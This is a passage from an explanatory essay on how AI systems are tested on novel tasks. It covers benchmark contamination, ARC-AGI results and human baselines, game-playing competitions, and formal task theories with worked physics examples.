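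But Majumdar's definition only covers systems that work within a fixed budget, so they have to stop. If the list of tasks is finite and a computer can do the scoring, a certifier could run the system on every task and add up the results. That might take an absurdly long time, but it is computable. With infinitely many tasks and a known distribution, the certifier could estimate the failure rate as precisely as needed, and only systems whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would remain undecided. Even where Rice's theorem does apply, it only rules out a procedure that is right about every possible system, so an evaluator could still have good grounds for a verdict on a particular one.

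Another of Majumdar's theorems states that an evaluator who watches a system attempt tasks drawn from the right distribution cannot settle, from any finite number of observations, whether the system is general for all possible distributions. This is true of borderline cases because, for any fixed number of tasks, some failure rates just above and just below the limit are too close to tell apart. Most cases are easier. For example, a system that fails 6% of the time would complete 300 random tasks without a failure less than once in ten million tests, so it is easy to distinguish from one that never fails.

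All these procedures work only if someone can describe μ or draw tasks from it. Nobody can do either for unanticipated tasks, and no amount of computing power makes up for the missing information.

### Who hasn't seen the task before?

Chollet distinguishes between situations that are new to a system and situations that are new to both the system and its developer. The distinction matters because a developer can solve a problem and build the solution into the system. In the 1960s, Evans's program ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles of the kind used in intelligence tests, using a method that Evans had worked out and written into it. A particular puzzle could be new to the program even though Evans had anticipated that kind of puzzle.

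A task can also be new to the evaluator, and a test can never include such a task because whoever writes a test item has already thought of it. The best an evaluator can do is find tasks that are new to the system and its developer, and use the results to predict performance on tasks that are new to everyone. That prediction assumes that the evaluator's ideas are a fair sample of what people will later ask for. The 300 bookings relied on the same kind of assumption, but the airline had records to work from, while the evaluator has to imagine the tasks.

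Chollet also describes levels of generalization, according to how far the new situations are from the familiar ones.

| Level | What the system can handle | Chollet's example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty, which it can work out completely | A noughts-and-crosses program that searches every position |
| Local | New cases from a known distribution | Telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
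| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations its makers couldn't foresee | Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

The calculation with 300 bookings covers local generalization. Unanticipated tasks belong to the broad and extreme levels, where nobody knows the distribution.

Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalization within the range of tasks people deal with, and doesn't consider success at every possible task a sensible goal. Even human intelligence is specialized. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of points, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than the simple rule of always going to the farthest point next. This fits the no-free-lunch theorems, since people evolved in a world where short routes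 were useful.

In 2019, Chollet thought that arguably no AI system had reached the broad level. Today's agents do a far greater variety of work, from repairing software to proving theorems. Variety alone doesn't show which level they have reached, because the levels depend on how new the tasks are, not how many there are.

### When the training set is most of the internet

A system with almost no ability to generalize can still perform very well if it has enough examples. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores situations with the right response to each. Given a new situation, it finds the most similar one it has stored and gives the same response. With unlimited examples, it could master any video game, but more examples would not make it better at handling situations unlike any of them. Chollet says that developers can "buy" skill in this way, either with training data or with knowledge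 they build into the system.

An evaluator can't tell from a high score whether a system worked out the answer or had seen something very similar. Chollet believed in 2019 that the neural networks of the time were much like the lookup table. To test whether that is true of current models, an evaluator has to know which tasks are unlike anything in the training data. That is very hard to establish for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Developers rarely let outsiders inspect the data, as Moritz Hardt implies when he points out that evaluators neither know nor control it.

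Even full access to the training data wouldn't settle whether a task is new. Suppose an evaluator invents a dispute over a minibar charge in a Lisbon hotel. A search of the data might find no such dispute in Portuguese, but thousands of English complaints about minibars and a Portuguese guide to consumer law. A text search can find exact copies, and cleverer methods can find paraphrases, but someone has to decide how similar a task can be to the data and still count as new. As with the airline's renamed button, that is a matter of judgment, because there is no measure of the distance between tasks.

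The evaluator may also misjudge which tasks are unfamiliar to an AI system. A problem the evaluator spent weeks inventing may be a common exercise in a field they don't know, and an everyday request may combine things that no training text has combined.

### Why a published test wears out

Once evaluators publish a test, developers can anticipate its tasks. They can read the items, study the rules and train their systems on similar problems. Text about the test, including solutions, may also end up in later training data unintentionally. Human intelligence tests have a related weakness, since they rely on people not having practised for them. Chollet points out that this condition is hard to enforce for machines, because their developers know the tests.

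Adding more tasks doesn't solve the problem. GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, are broader than any single benchmark, but developers know every kind of task in them and can prepare for each. Generating new items of the same kind doesn't help either if developers have the program that generates them. Some video-game tests, for example, create a new level for every attempt, but developers with the program can produce as much practice material as they like. Such a test measures local generalization, which may be exactly what a game company needs to know.

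Keeping the test items secret helps, but announcing a test reveals something about its contents, and so does every score. A developer who submits twenty versions of a system and releases the one with the best result has adapted the system to the test without seeing any items. The first result on a new test may therefore be better evidence about unanticipated tasks than any later one.

To keep testing for unanticipated tasks, evaluators have to keep inventing new ones, which brings back the problem of comparing scores from different tests. Giving this year's tasks to last year's system would help, if its developer still offers it. Reusing the old tasks would keep the test the same, but those tasks are no longer new.

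### Learning during the test

The system may also change during testing, because working on a task affects what it remembers and how it pursues its goals. This can happen even if evaluators hold the task and the environment constant, as Thórisson and colleagues require for a fair comparison. Ebtekar and colleagues note that language models can learn from the text in front of them without any change to their parameters. An assistant may therefore handle its tenth hotel dispute better than its first because it can still read the previous nine.

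Suppose two assistants each attempt 20 disputes in a row.

| | First 5 | Next 5 | Next 5 | Last 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant P | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 12 of 20 |
| Assistant Q | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 20 |

P and Q both score 60%. A traveller with a single dispute should choose Q, which succeeds in three of its first five attempts, while P succeeds in only one. A hotel-booking company that expects hundreds of disputes should probably choose P. The score of 60% doesn't describe P's performance at any stage of the test. If the test had been ten disputes long, P would have scored 30%.

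Majumdar's definition deals with this by treating the agent after n updates as a different agent from the one before them. Anyone who claims that a system can cope with a new task then has to state how much practice it gets first, and that practice counts against the budget. Evaluators can likewise begin to measure learning as well as skill by reporting results at several points instead of a single average.

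Evaluators could also clear the system's memory after every item. The attempts would then be independent, as the calculation with 300 bookings requires. But if customers use an assistant that remembers their earlier disputes, the evaluators will have tested a different system from the one in use. If they leave the memory alone, one early discovery may help with every later item, so 300 successes no longer count as 300 separate pieces of evidence. Evaluators usually repeat items to average out luck, but that doesn't help here, because the task is no longer new to a system that remembers its first attempt.

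## How have evaluators tried to test systems on new tasks?

Evaluators can't test a system on a task nobody has imagined, but they can keep a task secret from the system and its developer until the test begins. For twenty years researchers have done this mostly with games, which have clear outcomes and which a program can lose without harming anyone.

### Games the programmers had never seen

In 2005 a group at Stanford University led by Michael Genesereth launched an annual competition in general game playing. The organizers described each game's starting position, legal moves and winning conditions as logical statements in a formal language. Each program received this description shortly before the game, had a limited time to study it, and then played without help from its programmers. Programmers could not rely on preparation for one particular game, such as a stock of chess openings,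 because their program might have to play a different one, such as draughts on a cylinder.

CadiaPlayer, from Reykjavik University, won in 2007 and 2008 with a method that suits almost any game. It simulated large numbers of games from the current position and favoured the moves that most often led to a win. The same program could therefore play many games its makers had never seen. But the game description removed much of the difficulty by giving the program every rule and the exact goal, and the program could try out moves in simulation without consequences. Someone contesting a hotel bill has no complete rule book and can't rehearse the conversation repeatedly. The original game description language also couldn't describe games with dice or hidden cards.

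The General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, gave programs less information. Its organizers wrote small arcade games and kept the test games secret. In the main track, programs didn't receive the rules, but they could see the objects on the screen and use a simulator to check what a move would do. A later track removed the simulator, so programs had to learn by playing. Still, every test was a two-dimensional arcade game with a score and a handful of possible actions.

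In 2016, Thórisson and colleagues criticized hand-made video games as too specific and computer-generated tasks as too close to random. Random tasks are new, but compression experiments by Goldblum and colleagues suggest that real tasks have far more structure, so a system that does well on random tasks may have no skill that an airline could use.

### Changing the rules halfway through

In 2019, DARPA started SAIL-ON, a research programme on how AI systems cope with unexpected changes. Some teams built agents, and others invented changes to the agents' worlds and kept them secret from the builders. The worlds included Monopoly, a copy of Angry Birds, a game based on Minecraft, and cart-pole, in which an agent pushes a cart left and right to keep a pole balanced on top.

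Each trial was a series of games that began under familiar rules. At some point, without warning, the evaluators changed something about the game for the rest of the trial. They measured detection by how often an agent reported the change without first raising a false alarm, and by how many altered games it played before noticing. They measured adaptation by comparing the agent's performance after the change with its normal performance before it. In some trials they told the agent that a change had happened, which let them measure adaptation separately from detection.

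Suppose an agent wins 80% of its games before the change, 20% just after it, and 60% by the end of the trial, which is three-quarters of its old level. A single average over the trial would hide the drop and recovery, because a second agent that won a constant 40% after the change might have the same average.

*Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models* (Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent for the cart-pole world that uses an explicit model of the physics. The agent compares the model's predictions with what happens and treats a large mismatch as a sign that the world has changed. It then searches for a revision of the model, such as a longer pole, that would explain the mismatch. The agent adapted to one class of changes very quickly, and people could read the revised model to see what it had concluded. This method works best when the change involves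 something the model already represents.

SAIL-ON tested agents on altered versions of familiar worlds, so it is a good test for changes like the airline's renamed button, but it gives little evidence about how an agent would do an entirely different kind of job.

### How the first two ARC-AGI tests fell

Chollet's ARC-AGI series uses a new rule for every task. In the first two versions, a task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each at most 30 cells by 30. The test taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. The puzzles use no language and assume only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and that shapes can be symmetrical. For official scores, the evaluators use tasks that developers haven't seen.

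The second version kept the format but required more steps of reasoning. People take about 30 seconds on average for a task from the first version and 300 seconds for one from the second, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which now runs the tests.

| Version | Released | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | about 20% (competition winner, 2020) | 87.5% (o3, December 2024) |
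| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra with adapter, September 2026) |

The winner of the 2020 competition searched through combinations of hand-written operations on grids. Bigger language models at first raised scores only a little, from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Two methods then raised scores within months of each other. Competitors reached 53.5% with test-time training, which briefly retrains a model on a puzzle's examples before it answers. OpenAI's o3 model, which reasons at length before answering, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public tasks.

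The second version briefly reopened the gap. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the released o3, at its medium setting, scored 53.0% on the first version and 3.0% on the second. That year's competition winner reached 24% by training a small model on computer-generated puzzles and retraining it at test time. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

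The Foundation believes that part of this progress came from preparation for the test. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning. With millions of such puzzles in the training data, a new test puzzle is likely to resemble one of them, even if the test itself never leaked. The Foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta while solving a puzzle, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colour code. This shows that the model knew the format well, but it doesn't show how much that knowledge helped.

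Repeated scoring may also have made the secret tasks a less reliable test. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that competitors ran about 10,000 evaluations on the first version over four years, and that the benchmark's makers took this as a sign of overfitting. This fits Akhtar and colleagues' finding that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

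### A game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with 135 small turn-based games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use at most five keys, an undo action and a click on a cell. General game playing gave players a full description of the rules, but here the player has to discover the rules, the goal and what the keys do by acting. An easy first level introduces each game, and later levels combine what the player has learned.

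The Foundation set up a game studio to make the games and required each one to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. It judged two games probably too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined.

This is a rare attempt to measure how different tasks are, but it catches only near-duplicates. Suppose each of two games needs a 200-line program, and 150 of those lines could serve both. A combined program would need 250 lines, which is 37.5% shorter than the 400 lines of two separate programs. The games would therefore pass as distinct, even though they share three-quarters of their solution. They would fail only if the combined program needed just 200 lines, the length of the solution to one game.

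Developers can see 25 of the games. The Foundation keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics, so practice on the public set should help less. Companies that run their own models receive the 55 commercial test games during testing, which creates a small risk of a leak.

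The score depends on how many actions a system takes on first contact with a game. For each level, evaluators divide the human baseline by the system's number of actions and square the result:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level. One that takes ten times as many would get 1%, but the evaluators stop a run at five times the baseline to save money. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first has a weight of 1 and the fifth a weight of 5, out of a total of 15. A system can earn a small bonus for beating the baseline on a level, but its score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed.

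Say a system completes the first level at the baseline, takes twice the baseline on the second and third, and gets stuck on the fourth. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15 = 15%, although it finished three of the five levels.

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. Because of the scoring formula, these scores don't show whether a system failed at almost every game or made slow progress in all of them. For example, a system that finished only the first of five levels in every game, and took four times the baseline number of actions, would score (1/4)² × 1/15, or about 0.4%.

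### Which humans scored 100%?

When the Foundation announced the benchmark, it claimed that people can solve 100% of the games. It had tested more than 450 members of the public in San Francisco, who each got one attempt at a game and no instructions. A game qualified if at least two people, usually out of about ten, completed every level.

The 100% is therefore the share of games that at least one person solved. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, of which 145 (42%) succeeded. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of the 14 who played another did. ARC-AGI-2 has a similar gap. At least two people solved each task in its test sets, but the benchmark's website lists the average human score as 60%, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

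The baseline for efficiency is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck and doesn't represent the average tester. Until April 2026 the baseline was the second-best player, but the Foundation dropped this because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 60% may therefore do better than a typical person, but the launch models, at 0.5%, did far worse.

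### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. GPT-6 Astra followed in September with 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% with an adapter and 70.3% without one. Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness, with 81.2%.

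The adapter lets a model keep its private reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the history when it gets too long. The Foundation initially wanted to exclude any special software, because a developer can build knowledge of the games into it. Chollet later accepted general-purpose settings that are open to all users and were not developed for the benchmark, but conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported. The Foundation now publishes both results.

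The Foundation's early evidence against custom harnesses was mixed. Researchers built harnesses with access to only three games, and the Foundation then tried them on the rest of the public set. A harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but the model stayed at 0% on another. The Foundation concluded that such gains don't carry over to unseen games, but the gain did carry over to one of these two games, and by the Foundation's own account the researchers had seen neither. The other game, where the gain didn't carry over, is the one that only two of 14 people finished.

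Specialized systems have done well too. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, using software that had to run offline. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry's agent tests guesses about a game with short bursts of moves, then writes the confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts to files. Frieder attributes the result to a combination of many design choices.

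This rapid progress could mean that models have become better at learning new tasks or that developers have prepared them for this kind of test. The hidden games differ from the public ones, which favours the first explanation. The way Astra played also favours it, because Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning. A user provided some evidence from outside the benchmark by showing GPT-5.6 Sol beating a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, although that data could have included a great deal about the first Slay the Spire.

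The results of weaker models from October and November support the second explanation, at least for the older tests. On ARC Prize's results page, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on the first version of the test, 81.7% on the second and 2.55% on the third. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81%. High scores on new puzzles evidently didn't show that these models could handle new games. The models may lack a separate skill, exploring over many moves, but even then a buyer would have been wrong to take the earlier scores as evidence of a general ability to handle novelty.

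All the games share a format that developers have known since a public preview in July 2025. Their goals and rules are fixed, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize acknowledges that this leaves out the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. For example, a hotel manager may answer the same complaint differently on two days, and the customer may not know what would count as a good result. ARC Prize plans to release a fourth version in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

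### Measuring the learning itself

Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, argued in 2016 that most evaluations miss the very thing a general system needs for unanticipated tasks, which is the ability to change. They proposed treating performance as a function of three things:

P(X, A, K)

One measure is the performance of system A on task X when it has knowledge K. Since K grows with practice, evaluators can plot performance against training time and compare systems that began with different knowledge. They can also let a system practise on one task, test it on another to measure transfer, and then retest it on its old tasks to see what it has retained.

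Two assistants with the same final score on hotel disputes can look very different on these measures. The figures are invented.

| | Assistant R | Assistant V |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel disputes before any practice | 10% | 60% |
| Practice cases needed to reach 80% | 40 | 200 |
| Hotel disputes after 200 practice cases | 80% | 80% |
| Car-hire disputes afterwards, without practice on them | 55% | 20% |
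| Flight bookings before the practice | 90% | 90% |
| Flight bookings after the practice | 88% | 60% |

V starts with more relevant knowledge, learns slowly, and loses a third of its skill at bookings. R learns quickly and can use much of what it learned on a related task. An airline that will handle only hotel disputes could start with V and avoid the early failures. For work that nobody has anticipated, R looks much better, even though both would score 80% on a benchmark of hotel disputes taken after the practice.

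Bieger and colleagues also suggest counting the time spent on the first task. Suppose both assistants would need 100 practice cases to master car-hire disputes directly. If R needs only 30 after its 40 hotel cases, the total is 70, so starting with hotel cases saves time even for a company that cares only about car hire. If V needs 90 after its 200 hotel cases, the total is 290, which is 190 more than it would need if it practised only on car hire.

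The whole scheme is hard to apply to language models because evaluators rarely know K, the knowledge a model starts with. ARC-AGI-3 works around this by using games where prior knowledge should help little. The Foundation also estimates how few moves a player would need after fully understanding a game, and compares this with its testers' best first attempts. If a level takes 12 moves for someone who understands it and 30 on a first attempt, the player used the extra 18 to find out how it works.

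An OpenAI experiment in July 2026 shows how much a current model's performance can depend on retaining what it has learned. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see past moves and its own brief notes, but the oldest disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the history instead of cutting it off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much text.

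OpenAI had an interest in a higher score. It also changed two settings, so the final scores don't show how much each change contributed. But the Foundation's own tests of GPT-6 Astra on hidden games support the same conclusion. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter and 98.6% with it. So the same trained model can appear to learn slowly or quickly, depending on what the software around it allows it to remember.

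The score counts only moves in the game, not time or money, so a system can take any amount of time between moves without losing points. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers roughly $130 for a session in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved. Bieger and colleagues wanted evaluators to report such resources alongside accuracy, and the Foundation publishes the cost of each run.

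ARC-AGI-3 measures transfer only between levels of the same game. It doesn't test whether a model that has mastered ten games learns the eleventh faster, or whether it could still play the first one a month later. Bieger and colleagues warn that many machine-learning systems lose old skills when they learn new tasks. An agent that learns by keeping notes avoids this problem because its parameters stay the same, but it loses what it learned if someone deletes the notes.

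Averaging learning speed over many tasks brings back the problem of units, because fifty practice cases may be quick for learning to handle a legal dispute and slow for learning to change a seat. Bieger and colleagues say evaluators must therefore first correct for each task's size and complexity. They also propose plotting a system's performance against the distance between the tasks it has practised and the new one. If performance declined slowly with distance, that would be a reason to trust the system with unfamiliar work. To measure the distance between tasks, evaluators would need what the paper calls a "yet-to-be-invented task theory".

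## What would a formal theory of tasks contain?

Thórisson and colleagues sketched a task theory in 2016 and listed six things it should let people do.

1. Compare tasks, whether or not they are alike. An evaluator could then say how far a hotel dispute is from a flight booking.
2. Move between the specific and the abstract. The Lisbon trip is a case of reserving something scarce before a deadline, and so is booking an operating theatre.
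3. Estimate the time, energy, cost of errors and other resources that a task requires.
4. Characterize tasks by measurable properties, such as observability (how much of the relevant situation the agent can see), feedback latency (how long it waits to learn the effect of an action) and the kind of instructions it receives.
5. Split a task into subtasks, down to its smallest elements.
6. Construct new tasks by combining or varying old ones, or from a specification.

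With such a theory, a program could generate thousands of variants of a task and run them in simulation. Evaluators might learn, for example, how quickly an assistant's success rate falls as feedback gets slower. They could then use the speed of feedback in a new task to predict the assistant's success rate, even if the test had included nothing like that task.

Existing methods cover small parts of this list. METR's human working times estimate one resource, and the ARC Prize Foundation's check for duplicate games compares tasks by the length of the programs that solve them. Thórisson and colleagues want to get all six from a single description of the task. They also hope to use that description to teach AI systems, by giving them simplified versions of a task's parts before the whole task, and to predict what a design will need before anyone builds it.

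They base the theory on physics because anyone can measure the features of tasks and environments, while researchers still disagree about what intelligence is. Earlier work took other approaches. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), for example, analysed the difficulty, composition and decomposition of tasks as part of a project to measure the abilities of humans, animals and machines.

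### Worlds, goals and bodies

The largest unit in the theory is a world, which has five parts:

W = ⟨V, F, S₀, D, R⟩

The table explains them using the paper's example of an agent driving a car to a target, and applies them to the Lisbon trip.

| Part | Meaning | Driving a car | Booking a flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| V, variables | Everything that can change or hold a value | Time, energy, position, velocity, power, mass | Free seats, fares, money on the card, reservations, time |
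| F, dynamics | Rules that turn one state of the world into the next | Newton's laws | A sale removes a seat and charges the card |
| S₀, initial state | The value of every variable at the start | Position 2, velocity 0, energy 10 | Nine seats free, no reservation |
| D, domains | The values each variable may take | Power from 0 to 10 | Seats in whole numbers from 0 up |
| R, relations | Statements that are always true | None needed | Seats sold plus seats free equals the size of the cabin |

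An environment is a part of this world, ideally the part that matters for the task. Goals (states to reach) and failures (states to avoid) are usually partial states, which give values for only some variables. For example, the Lisbon customer cares about the reservation and the price but not about how many seats remain for other people. A solution is a sequence of actions that reaches every goal and avoids every failure.

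Many writers distinguish tasks that require achieving a state from tasks that require maintaining one. Thórisson and colleagues treat both as the same kind of goal with different durations, since any state has to last at least long enough for someone to detect it. Crossing a finishing line and balancing a pole for an hour can then be described in the same format.

The theory divides the agent into a body and a controller, and counts only the body as part of the task. The body is a list of variables the agent can read and a list of variables it can set. The controller decides what to do. Thórisson and colleagues leave the controller out because they don't want to mix up the learner with what it has to learn. If a description of the booking task mentioned how well the assistant plans, evaluators couldn't use it to compare assistants that plan differently. The body has to be included because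 it changes what is possible. For example, an assistant that can see only the cheapest fare has a different task from one that can see them all.

### A car with ten joules of fuel

In the driving example, a car of mass 2 stands still at position 2 on a frictionless surface. The agent must get it past position 10 in under five seconds and have some of its 10 units of energy left. The only thing the agent can set is the power, from 0 to 10, and the only thing it can read is the position. It has no fuel gauge. (The paper gives energy in joules, so the natural units for the rest are kilograms, metres and seconds.)

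Suppose the agent picks one power setting, P, and keeps it until the car arrives. After t seconds the engine has supplied P × t joules, and without friction all of it has gone into the car's motion. With a mass of 2, the velocity is therefore √(P × t). Adding up the distance covered from moment to moment gives ⅔ × √P × t^(3/2), and the car has 8 metres to go, so

time = (12 / √P)^(2/3)

At a power of 1, the car takes 5.24 seconds and is late. At 2, it takes 4.16 seconds and uses 8.3 joules, which is within both limits. At 3, it runs out of fuel before it arrives. The deadline requires a power of at least 1.15, and the energy budget requires less than 2.63, so about 15% of the settings between 0 and 10 succeed.

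Thórisson and colleagues give two solutions, but neither quite solves the task they set. The economical solution uses a power of 0.15 and leaves 8.52 joules, but it takes 9.865 seconds, almost twice the time allowed. The fastest solution takes 2.863 seconds. It runs the engine at full power for one second and then lets the car coast, but this uses all the fuel, and the goal requires some to remain. If the engine runs at full power for 0.9 seconds instead, the car arrives after 2.97 seconds with 1 joule left, which meets the goal.

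The paper also suggests harder variants, such as requiring the car to stop at the target or return to the start. Both are impossible under the given dynamics, because nothing can reduce the car's velocity. Evaluators can work this out from the task description without testing any agents. A theory that let them do the same for larger tasks would be very useful, because they now sometimes discover that a task is unsolvable only after every system has failed it.

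### What share of the possible actions succeeds?

Thórisson and colleagues propose measuring a task by the ratio of solutions to possible action sequences. An agent that chose a sequence uniformly at random would succeed with a probability equal to that ratio. They don't calculate it for the car, but the 15% is such a ratio if the agent must choose one setting and keep it.

The ratio falls as the deadline gets shorter, as it should. With a deadline of four seconds, the power has to be between 2.25 and 2.63, and only about 4% of settings succeed. With any deadline under 3.8 seconds, none do. The ratio therefore measures how much harder a shorter deadline makes the task. Nobody has a similar measure of how much harder it is to book a flight when a third passenger is added.

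But these figures assume that the agent can't touch the pedal again. Suppose it instead runs the engine at full power for up to one second and then coasts.

| Deadline | Constant settings that succeed | Full-power bursts that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 15% | 73% |
| 4 seconds | 4% | 57% |
| 3.5 seconds | None | 41% |

Bursts do better because the car gains its speed early and keeps it. Meeting the five-second deadline takes at least 5.8 joules with a constant setting, but 2.7 with the shortest successful burst. An evaluator who considered only constant settings would call the 3.5-second task impossible, even though a random burst would succeed two times in five.

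Both columns have the same car, fuel and target, and differ only in the list of available actions. If the agent could instead choose bursts of up to five seconds, the share that met the five-second deadline would fall from 73% to 15%, because every burst of a second or more empties the tank. If the agent chose at random between off and full power every tenth of a second, it would succeed less than 3% of the time. The measured difficulty of this task therefore varies widely with how the available actions are defined.

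One possible defence is that the agent's body settles the matter, since it determines what the agent can set and how finely. That works for a robot whose motor accepts a new command every tenth of a second. But the ratio then describes a task together with a particular body, so two agents with different bodies get different figures for what most people would call the same job.

Nobody can list all the action sequences for larger tasks. Thórisson and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio for small tasks and combining the results, and they note that the ratios multiply when one task follows another. Two five-second drives in a row would have a ratio of 0.15 × 0.15, or about 2%. This is correct if the second drive starts with the car at rest and the tank full. But suppose the car completes the first drive at a constant power of 2, gets a full tank and continues for another 8 metres without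 stopping. It is already moving at 2.9 metres a second, so it would arrive in time with the engine off, and any setting up to about 4.5 succeeds. The ratio for the second drive is then 45%, not 15%.

Real tasks, including flight bookings, are often linked in this way. To combine ratios correctly, an evaluator has to know how each way of finishing one subtask affects the next one, which is much of the work the shortcut was supposed to avoid.

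The ratio also doesn't measure what a task involves. Rolling a six with a fair die succeeds 17% of the time, close to the 15% for the drive, but practicing one doesn't help with the other. Thórisson and colleagues would get a fuller comparison by measuring the ratio under several kinds of limit, including time and energy, and using the results as a task's coordinates in a space. Distances in that space would be physical measurements of how similar the odds of success are, but two tasks could be close together and still require entirely different knowledge.

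### Building tasks from parts

*FraMoTEC* (Thorarensen, Thórisson and colleagues, 2016) turned the sketch into software. A designer builds a task from objects with physical properties, rules for how they change, motors, sensors and goals. For example, the task of moving a car towards a line becomes a parking task if the designer requires the car to stop between two points. The software can also vary starting values to produce a family of similar tasks.

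For a given task, the program can draw a curve of the least energy needed for each finishing time, and evaluators can plot every attempt on the same chart. An advantage of physical units is that this shows how far an agent is from the best that any agent could do, rather than only how far it is from a perfect score on a benchmark's items.

The researchers tried the framework on a simple reinforcement learner, a program that learns from rewards. They gave it easier starting positions first and then 200 attempts at each of two tasks. In one, it had to move an object to a target within 60 seconds, using at most 5,000 joules. In the other, it also had to switch on a plotter once the object was in place, and the object couldn't move while the plotter was on. A hand-written controller for the plotter task performed much better and more consistently than the learner, but it never improved. This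 was expected because the programmers had built in knowledge that the learner had to acquire.

They also ran another hand-written controller on tasks with 10 and 20 objects to move. Doubling the number of objects less than doubled the time and energy the controller needed. The rule for multiplying ratios would suggest a much steeper rise in difficulty. If every object were as hard to place as the car in the driving example, a random agent's chance of success would be about five in a billion with ten objects, and the square of that with twenty. The number of lucky sequences is therefore a poor guide to how much effort a competent agent needs.

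Thorarensen and colleagues describe their analysis tools as very limited. They leave for future work a theory that would predict how adding a goal or dimension changes the minimum time and energy. So the framework met the sixth requirement, constructing tasks, much better than it met the others.

### Counting causes instead of solutions

*Towards a Theory of Causally Grounded Tasks* (Belenchia, 2021), a master's thesis that Thórisson co-supervised, describes a task as a graph of causes. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means the first variable directly affects the second. Some points are variables the controller can set, some are readings it receives, and some are goals. A reading and the thing it measures are separate points, so the graph can show something interfering with a sensor without moving the object in front of it.

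Belenchia's main example is the cart-pole task, which the SAIL-ON trials also used. Each push affects the acceleration of the cart and the pole. Those accelerations change the velocities, which change the cart's position and the pole's angle. Six equations describe the whole system.

The thesis uses "intricacy" for how complicated a task is, regardless of who attempts it. Belenchia's preferred measure is the smallest number of cause-and-effect models an agent would need to represent the relations leading to a goal. Suppose a lamp lights up when three on/off switches are in the right positions, so an agent needs at most eight tries to light it. Adding 997 switches that aren't connected to anything doesn't change the intricacy, because they don't affect the lamp.

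They do make the task harder for an agent that doesn't know which switches matter. Belenchia therefore defines difficulty separately, as a combination of the task's intricacy and the agent's understanding. The calculation excludes anything the agent already knows how to do. Slow feedback, misleading correlations, tight limits on time and energy, and mistakes the agent can't undo also increase difficulty but not intricacy.

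The graph also gives a rule for splitting a task. Opening a bicycle lock with three separate number wheels has three subgoals, because each wheel is an independent mechanism. If one wheel sets the first two digits together, there are only two subgoals. The rule is the best answer in this work to the requirement for decomposition, because the division depends on how the lock works rather than on the evaluator's preferences.

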